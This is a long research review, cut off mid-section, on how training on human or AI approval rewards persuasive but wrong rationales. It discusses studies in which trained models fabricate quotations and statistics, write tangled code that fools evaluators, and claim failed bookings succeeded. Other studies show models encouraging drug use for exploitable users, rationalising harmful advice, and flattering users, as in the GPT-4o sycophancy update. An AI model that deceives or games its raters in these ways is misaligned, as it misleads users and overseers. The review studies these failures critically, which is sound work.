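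Some of the most influential features responded to stock phrases. One lowered the reward for "I don't know", and switching it off raised a reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. A reply that told the user "You're right" and admitted to being wrong scored much higher than a plain correct answer, and the same happened with several other simple questions.

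Web addresses lowered the reward. A commenter on the post counted 940 training comparisons in which only the rejected reply contained one, and 199 in which only the preferred reply did. Raters may have had good reasons, for instance if the model had made up the links. But a reward model that penalises all links will also discourage rationales that link to real sources, one of the easiest ways to let a reader check a claim.

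This model is weak evidence about reward models in general. It is small and old, and commenters considered both the model and its training data poor. The researchers looked only at the 2,000 comparisons with the largest differences in reward, out of about 155,000, and tested short prompts. Switching off the features they found didn't account for all of the differences in reward. Many other features looked sensible, such as those for staying on topic and using correct grammar. One commenter suggested that odd test replies might bring out crude scoring patterns that matter less for the text the model normally scores.

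A later study, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), reports features that sound more substantial. One responds to structured, analytical content in calculations, programming and mathematics, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions after reading texts that activated the features. Analysis can be structured without being correct, so the first feature could raise the reward for a flawed proof as much as for a valid one.

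### What this means for the predictions

Three of the five predictions depend on features that these studies didn't measure. No published study appears to have coded preference data for the number of causes in a rationale, its latent scope or its appeal to purposes. None of the 160 features that Movva and colleagues list concerns any of these. The closest, a feature in Community Alignment for taking a broad approach without singling out any one element, raised the chance of winning by 3 points, but it concerns advice more than causes.

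This doesn't show that raters have no such preferences. The method looks for at most 32 features in each dataset, so it finds only common differences between replies. A dataset also can't reveal a preference unless the replies differ in the relevant way. If both replies about the slow laptop mention only one fault, the rater can't show a preference for an explanation with two. In PRISM, which drew its replies from 21 models, the replies differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four replies with "diverse values", they differed mainly in topic. To test the first prediction, researchers would probably have to write pairs of rationales that differ in the number of causes.

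The importance of completeness in the study by Li and colleagues is consistent with the prediction that raters favour fewer causes for simple questions, because a complete solution to an equation contains all the necessary steps, and these form a single chain. Pacer and Lombrozo's participants had little objection to long chains, as long as few causes were left unexplained. The importance of completeness in a proof is not evidence for or against the second prediction, that people want one cause to cover every fact they mention.

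Some indirect evidence on the third prediction, that rationales will leave out implications a rater can't check, comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. It compared replies that made many broad claims with replies of similar length that went into depth on one point. Reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. The paper suggests that vague statements may do well in training data because they are harder to prove false. If so, models would learn to avoid all kinds of specific claims, including ones a reader could check. But the people in this comparison were three of the researchers, who knew the field, and less expert raters might have liked the vague replies more.

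The results for jargon count somewhat against the fourth prediction, that irrelevant technical detail would become more common when raters are hurried. People disliked jargon that replaced plain words, but they had to justify each choice in writing, so they were probably not in much of a hurry. The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience also differed in that they added a readable sentence and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. A rater could therefore dislike jargon such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" and still be impressed by an irrelevant remark about the frontal lobe.

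The fifth prediction, that these effects shrink where checking is easy, has the most support, though that support is indirect. Correctness predicted votes on mathematics and logic, where a reader can often check a step without looking anything up. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked replies down much more for refusals, which anyone can see, than for factual errors, which take effort to find. They also agreed more about refusals. But refusals may have lowered scores more because they make a reply useless, while a summary with one false detail can still be helpful. A proper test would keep the error the same and change only how easy it is to find.

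## Experiments that train models on approval

Records of past choices can show what raters favour, but researchers have to train a model on raters' approval, and compare its replies before and after, to see how it responds to that reward. Experiments of this kind have mostly measured whether people accepted wrong answers or reacted warmly to the replies. None counted the causes in a rationale or looked for false purposes, so the results are better evidence of how preferences become rewards than of any particular explanatory virtue.

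### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness separately from approval.

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Several people with no time limit had settled the right answers. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

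Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the reading questions, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The researchers first trained each model to imitate sample answers, then used reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they ran the reinforcement learning twice, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about similar reading passages and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable approximation of how their evaluators judged programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans' verdicts.

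People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

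| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators made errors 58.5% of the time after training, more often than if they had guessed at random.

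Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the change. Evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The reading task was very hard, and evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

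### How the arguments changed

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One question was about academic journals that are free to read, and the wrong answer was that redirecting money to them would increase publishers' funds. Before training, the model argued for this answer in a muddled paragraph about publishers having more to invest. After training, it gave what looked like quotations, with named researchers and estimates of billions of dollars a year in benefits to national economies. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Real figures of this kind would also have been irrelevant, because they don't measure publishers' income.

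The trained model also contradicted itself less. An evaluator caught one argument from before training because it defended option A at the start and option B at the end. After training, arguments for wrong answers tended to stick to one option, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler, so a hurried reader had fewer signs of a mistake.

These arguments are relevant to the prediction that rationales will leave out implications a rater can't check. In this experiment, training favoured adding specific claims that few people could check in three minutes. The result doesn't refute the prediction, because a quotation isn't an unobserved effect of a cause. But it strengthens the reason for doubting the prediction, which is that a false detail isn't penalised if nobody checks it.

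The trained model's wrong programs had more tangled logic than the original model's and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make code easier to follow. They also avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which a wrong program could pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator.

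Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. More of the outputs were right, and the wrong ones misled people far less often than after training on approval. But because the reward didn't depend on the argument, the arguments for answers to reading questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

### What the reward model could not see

Other researchers later examined the experiment's code and found faults that could explain much of the result. On the reading questions, the reward model received the question, the options and the model's argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared these openings with the full passages for the researchers and judged the opening insufficient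 to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. A model that sees only the opening can rarely learn which answer is right, but it can still learn to argue better. In the researchers' own runs of the original code, the trained models answered almost every question with the same letter.

The original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the list also leaves the passage out of the inputs for the model being trained, which was given part of it, so readers could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

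The re-analysis then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. It gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and made the model in training reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Because these repairs changed several things at once, the researchers also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but without the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passages produced most of the gain. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, did not return, so it may depend on the particular model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

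The re-analysis covers only one of the three settings, and no people judged the new arguments, so we don't know whether evaluators would still have accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers did not retrain the programming model. They only noted that about a third of the problem descriptions were truncated during its training and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They wanted to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long article, and they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. The critics objected that the judges in the earlier work behind this design had help, such as automatic checks of quotations,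 and that the paper never explained the choice.

The two sides disagree about whether the training was realistic, but the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained model than from the original. Both sides also accept that the reward model could not check the answers, and under that condition approval depended on the quality of the argument. The weight on accuracy in the reward formula was therefore close to zero. When the reward model had access to the passage, training improved accuracy. That fits the prediction that appeal has less effect when answers are easy to check, although the judge here was a reward model and not a person.

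### Preferred explanations and correct decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on people's preferences between explanations, then tested whether the explanations helped. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. Half the posts were by people, and half were rewrites by GPT-5.4. Each explanation was a short list of things to look for, with no verdict.

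One post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint could point to the balanced contrast, which suggests an AI wrote it, or to the informal, emotional words, which suggest a person did. Both hints describe the text correctly, but an AI wrote the post, so only the first supports the right answer.

The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations from 1,819 people. They built a reward model from these choices, then trained Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to score well on it. In 550 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's explanation to one from an untrained commercial model 62.2% of the time. Another 1,277 people then judged new posts, either without help or with explanations from a single source. The table gives some of the results, adjusted for differences between participants and posts.

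| Explanation shown with the post | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained Qwen model | 51.2% |
| From a model trained on people's preferences | 54.0% |
| From a model trained to give correct verdicts itself | 54.7% |
| From a model trained to help readers decide correctly | 63.8% |

Preference training did no visible harm here, but it helped little, if at all. Only 97 people saw explanations from the preference-trained model and 60 saw the untrained model's, so the 2.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The last row shows that explanations in the same format could help readers much more.

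The gain was probably so small because people's choices gave the reward model almost no information about accuracy. Shu and colleagues looked at AI-written posts for which one explanation pointed towards an AI and the other towards a person, as classified by GPT-5.4. People chose the explanation that pointed towards an AI 50.8% of the time. When the explanations differed by more than 50 words, people chose the longer one 58.7% of the time.

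Readers tended to follow the explanation when judging who wrote a post. In earlier data from the same project, people identified AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed towards an AI and 37.3% of the time when it pointed towards a person. After preference training, fewer than 40% of the explanations for AI-written posts pointed towards an AI.

In one of the paper's examples, a post by an unemployed graduate, the untrained model's hint was to look for phrases like "losing hope". The model trained on preferences picked out similar phrases and added that they "indicate genuine personal distress rather than detached analysis". Such an interpretation may make a hint more satisfying, but the trained model's hints for a second post were much plainer, so the change may not be typical.

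The model trained to give correct verdicts was right 85.6% of the time on its own, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7%of the time. As in Wen and colleagues' correctness training, a model could learn to answer well without learning to write rationales that helped people judge.

Other comparisons have found that truthfulness declined. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF and reports that the training systematically produces indifference to truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training models to persuade tended to make their claims less accurate where it made the models more persuasive. In the same study, fine-tuning on examples raised accuracy by about 5 points but did not significantly affect persuasiveness. But persuasion is a narrower goal than approval, and a convenient falsehood is more likely to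 be rewarded when the goal is to change someone's political views than when it is to answer a question well.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Training a chatbot on its own users' reactions adds another problem, because the conversation can reveal what sort of person is giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from other language models, which played the users.

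In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told of an error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

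Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to steer users away from making them.

The model's reasons changed along with its behaviour. The researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before it replied. Its reasoning almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message, even though its training had included no such reasoning. When asked afterwards to justify its replies, the model reliably described them as harmless. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Their evidence is a qualitative reading of examples, and they can't tell whether the reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its replies. Still, the examples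 suggest that rewarding an answer can lead a model to produce appealing reasons for it even when nobody rates the reasons.

The researchers designed some of these users to be exploitable and acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic. Their experiments can show what training might do if some users gave such feedback, but not how many real users would.

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn to target only the weaknesses that annotators tend to share, which may include the explanation preferences that psychologists have measured. Replacing users with annotators may therefore reduce flattery tailored to one person but do little to stop a model from learning to write the tidy explanations that many people like.

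### Training on real users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this kind of training on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, which are hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. They then combined this reward, at either a small or a larger weight, with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

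In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger rise means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Scores from the helpfulness reward model, which the researchers had trained on annotators' comparisons, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness, which describes the version with the small weight more accurately than the other.

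Replies became more cheerful but not longer, and they included more goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model wrote a goodbye turn after turn. It had learned to produce a feature that accompanied approval but probably didn't cause it.

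The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues don't report whether the chatbot's explanations became less accurate. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where many replies may not contain a rationale. But if developers used this reward for factual questions, it would do little to discourage false explanations that users liked.

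OpenAI used such training in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

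The update combined the new reward based on users' ratings with other changes, including ones involving the model's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

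Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well.

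Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. A developer could try the same with other unwanted features of a rationale, but would first have to detect them. Agreement with the user is fairly easy to detect, but an explanation that leaves out a real cause can look just like a complete one unless the developer already knows the causes.

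## Whether AI judges share the human preferences

Where AI judges have replaced paid raters, the experiments on people can predict what training rewards only if the judges share people's preferences. A model might have acquired these preferences from the human writing it was trained on, or from preference training on human choices. But it might not share all of them, because it doesn't get bored during long series of comparisons and has been trained on more biology than most raters study.

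*XAI-Arena* (2026) cites studies that found moderate to strong correlations between AI and human judgments on many subjective tasks. This general agreement is weak evidence that AI judges share a particular human bias. An AI judge and a person could agree on most pairs of replies because both mark down irrelevant or ungrammatical ones, even if only the person prefers explanations with fewer causes.

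### Explanations by purpose

The most direct test concerns teleological explanations, which many people accept even when they are false. *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis Kędra defended at the University of Warsaw in June 2026, tested how two of Google's Gemini models evaluate explanations of fictional biological traits. According to the abstract, the models strongly preferred mechanistic explanations in four experiments. These explanations cite physical processes or parts. The models were also sensitive to structure-function fit, as people are, and to whether an explanation gave an adequate cause. Kędra concludes that the models don't reproduce the human bias.

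This counts against the prediction that false purposes will become more common, at least where an AI judge supplies the reward. But two models from one company can't represent all AI judges. Biologists also accept both mechanisms and purposes as explanations for many traits, so a judge that prefers mechanisms may still accept a false purpose, such as trees producing oxygen so that animals can breathe. A judge that strongly prefers mechanisms might even reward irrelevant mechanistic detail, though that is only a guess.

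Older models gave purpose a large role in a different task. *You are what you're for*, by Zhang, She and colleagues, asked GPT-3 and BLOOM to classify things that scientists had transformed. In one story, a chicken still looks like a chicken but no longer produces eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter, like a worm, and the models were asked which of the two it is. Changing a thing's purpose raised the chance that GPT-3 would call it the new thing by about 80 percentage points, while changing its appearance raised it by 11. Purpose also mattered more than what the thing was made of, by a wide margin for animals and artefacts but only slightly for things like clouds and lightning. The pattern was much weaker in BLOOM's answers.

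In earlier studies, people also sorted transformed things by purpose. But classifying something is different from explaining why it exists. Someone could classify a worm by what it does without thinking that this explains why worms exist. GPT-3 is also several generations older than current Gemini models, so the two results don't conflict.

Some researchers use "teleological bias" to mean a different error, assuming that an interrupted project reached its goal. Most of the models tested in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) did badly on cases like this, such as one in which a storm destroyed a building's frame before the roof was on.

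### Explaining away

A judge comparing an explanation that cites one cause with an explanation that cites two needs to know how evidence for one cause affects the probability of the other. Suppose that 10% of laptops have a failing disk and 10%, independently, have a clogged fan. Either fault makes a laptop slow, and nothing else does. About 53% of slow laptops have a failing disk. If a technician finds that a slow laptop has a clogged fan, the chance that its disk is also failing drops to 10%, because the fan accounts for the slowness. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away".

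Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested four models on problems of this form that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high social mobility. The students explained away only weakly, so learning that one cause was present made them think the other only slightly less likely. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating the presence of one cause as making the other more likely.

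Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They measured explaining away as

P(cause 1, given the effect but not cause 2) − P(cause 1, given the effect and cause 2)

For the failing disk, this is 100% − 10%, or 90 points. The students' figure was about 10 points, and most models' figures were much higher. The problems didn't state how common or how strong the causes were, so there is no correct figure. When nobody had observed the effect, most models also treated the two causes as independent, as the problems specified, but students tended to think that one cause made the other more likely.

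The students allowed more than most models did for causes that the problem left out. Most models treated the listed causes as nearly sufficient to produce the effect, and as almost its only possible causes. The instructions didn't say whether to consider other causes, so people and models may have read them differently.

If AI judges evaluate rationales in the same way, they may be good at spotting a superfluous second cause. But they could also be too ready to accept a short list of causes as complete, which would be a serious fault when judging an answer about an event with many causes, such as the fall of Rome. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. A judge that evaluates a long, padded reply without reasoning first may therefore reason less well about causes than these results suggest.

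Models share some human errors about causes. Suppose 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't take it. The pill made no difference, but people often conclude from data like these that it worked. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro systematically inferred causes that the data didn't support.

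### People and models rating the same explanations

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with 14 models as judges of explanations for film recommendations. A language model wrote the explanations from prompts containing different information. The judges rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how satisfying and persuasive they were. The table gives the average ratings for the five kinds of explanation that people saw, with ranks in brackets.

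| What the prompt for the explanation contained | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a layperson and make the system transparent, but no facts about the user or the system | 3.63 (1) | 3.55 (2) |
| The same instructions and the user's viewing history | 3.57 (2) | 3.54 (3) |
| Instructions to write for a layperson, and the viewing history | 3.50 (3) | 3.47 (4) |
| The viewing history | 3.49 (4) | 3.58 (1) |
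| The chain of links that led the system to the film | 3.12 (5) | 2.61 (5) |

The explanations people liked most could not have been factual, because the model that wrote them had no information about the user's tastes or how the system worked. It made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. The AI judges ranked these explanations second. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect explanations that aren't factual. The only explanations based on how the system actually arrived at the film ranked last with both people and the AI judges.

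People and models both rated longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.458 and 0.506, respectively). Both also rated text higher when it was harder to read, and models did so more strongly. The explanations in the last row averaged only about 28 words, so their low ratings probably account for part of the correlation with length. People and models agreed only on which kind of explanation was worst, but the differences among the other four were small. People also agreed so little with one another that their ranking is a weak standard for judging the models.

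The models also rated the quality of the recommendation itself, and these ratings changed with the explanation even though the film stayed the same. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the study's 18 kinds of explanation. If AI judges in preference training behave like this, an appealing rationale could raise the score of the answer it accompanies.

Other work suggests that AI judges can exaggerate human tastes or depart from them. In the edited pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, AI judges favoured the altered replies more than people did, especially the vague and sycophantic ones. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes an automated search for biases in AI judges, lists an "explanation bias" towards detailed explanations even when they contain errors, and a "complexity bias" towards elaborate solutions when simpler ones would work as well. The complexity bias is nearly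 the opposite of the students' preference for a single disease, although an elaborate solution doesn't necessarily involve more causes.

### Models judging their own explanations

AI judges may prefer text they wrote themselves, a preference no human rater could share. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, had six models explain why certain scenarios showed social bias, then asked each model whether it agreed with the explanations. Every model ranked its own explanations higher than the other models ranked them. The preference was strongest in DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

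This could be favouritism, but a model may also agree with its own explanations because the same knowledge and mistakes affect both its writing and its judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two possibilities. On questions that the judge had answered wrongly, they measured how often it preferred its own answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 41% of the time, so its votes for its own answers were not evidence of favouritism.

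Across the replicated experiments, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Some self-preference remained in certain models. For example, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points on one test.

Telling a judge that it wrote something can also change the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models choose story elements from a fixed list, so that no model could recognise its own writing style. When the judges weren't told who had made a selection, they showed no overall self-preference after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another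 language model" raised its score by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

Developers can leave out such labels, but it is harder to remove traces of the author from the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, and that self-preference is linked to how predictable the text is to the judge. Shared ignorance may be a bigger problem for rationales. When the model in training is also the judge, as in DeepSeek's recent recipe, it will often miss the same errors it makes as a writer.

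### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Many AI judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which lets researchers check whether the judges chose the better reply for its accuracy or its appeal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 19 models this way in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team. They used comparisons for which human experts had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Each judge listed its five main reasons, and another model measured how many of the experts' points the list contained. Even the best judges included only around 40% of them.

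In one comparison, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o3-mini both chose the same reply as the expert. o3 found that the other reply broke the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini matched none of them. It credited the winning reply for its emoji and for a heading that promised ads "Under 100 Characters", but did not check their length. It might have rated a reply with the same heading and ads that were too long just as highly.

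A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, since the judge may have noticed a valid point that the expert left out. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the verdict. But the effects of training are harder to dismiss. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge only on whether its verdicts matched people's, the score for its reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

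They then trained a judge by rewarding it only when its verdict was right, and rewarding it more when its reasons were closer to the experts'. Its score for reasons rose to 0.37, one-sided praise almost disappeared, and its verdicts became more accurate. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasons. Training a judge to match the experts' reasons would also teach it any bias in them. For example, if experts praised an explanation for tracing everything to one cause, the judge would learn to do the same.

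*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in other judges. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed reasons, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A judge that guesses between two replies will be right half the time, whereas a model can rarely guess the answer to a hard mathematics problem. In one example from the paper, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the one that listed several connected factors. The human critic chose the same answer because the other contained errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. A judge applying the AI's stated reason would favour a longer list of causes even if some were false.

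A judge's score can also leave out information that the model has. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that simple predictors using a few dozen internal features of two AI judges predicted experts' ratings of summaries better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. A judge that misjudges a flawed rationale may therefore still have detected the flaw.

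### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given Lombrozo's task to the same model before and after preference training, which would be the most direct test of whether the model acquires people's preference for fewer causes. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether models produce the simplest correct hypothesis, but not which of two explanations they prefer. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports that models, like people, learn a concept more easily when a short logical formula can express it, but this is a different kind of simplicity from having few causes.

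The closest evidence on training concerns other biases. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models acquire their cognitive biases mainly while learning to predict text, and later instruction training has a much smaller effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites studies in which some biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while instruction training gave other models new biases. An AI judge could therefore prefer simple explanations without having learned to from raters, or could lose that preference in later training.

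The experiment would need new stories, because models may have learned the published ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of a model called Jev on a classic problem in which people wrongly judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than just to have the job. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times.

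Researchers could write new stories like Lombrozo's and measure the probability that each version of the model assigns to the single disease and to the pair. From these probabilities, they could estimate the single disease's advantage in each version and compare it with the students' 4 to 1. If that advantage grew after preference training, the training would be the likely cause, but not necessarily because of the raters' preference for simplicity. To test whether that preference was responsible, the researchers could train a second copy on the same pairs of replies, always marking the more probable explanation as the better one, and see whether the single disease's advantage grew in that copy too.

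## What persuasive rationales do to the people who read them

People who read a trained model's rationales must decide whether to believe its answers. Rewarding appealing rationales in training would matter less if those rationales helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Several experiments have tested whether they do by showing people an AI's answer with or without a rationale (usually called an "explanation" in this field) and recording what they decide.

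Readers' overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help in this way. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make readers agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 yes-or-no decisions, readers get 7 more right where the model is right and 3 fewer where it is wrong. They gain 4 correct decisions without getting any better at spotting errors. If the model were right only half the time, they would gain nothing. It is therefore more useful to measure readers' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

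### Persuasive narratives

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, using a table of facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

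Every participant saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read a short explanation, which the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy and raise reliance (how often people followed the AI's prediction).

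Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. The type of explanation accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in accuracy, after setting aside the difference between the two tasks, and about 3% of the variation in reliance. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations was of borderline significance, and reliance seemed to taper off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

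Telling a model to be persuasive therefore doesn't guarantee a more appealing explanation. Preference training rewards whatever raters find convincing, so its effect could be larger than this experiment suggests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained on a proxy for their approval.

Marusich and colleagues also report exploratory analyses, which need confirmation in new experiments. Much of the extra reliance seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise. People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. About 23% of participants in the two persuasive groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% in the other two, but the differences between groups were not statistically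 significant.

### Right and wrong answers compared

Four other studies report separate figures for right and wrong answers. In the earliest, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checked claims that others had written to fool fact-checkers. Some of the checkers read an explanation by a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims.

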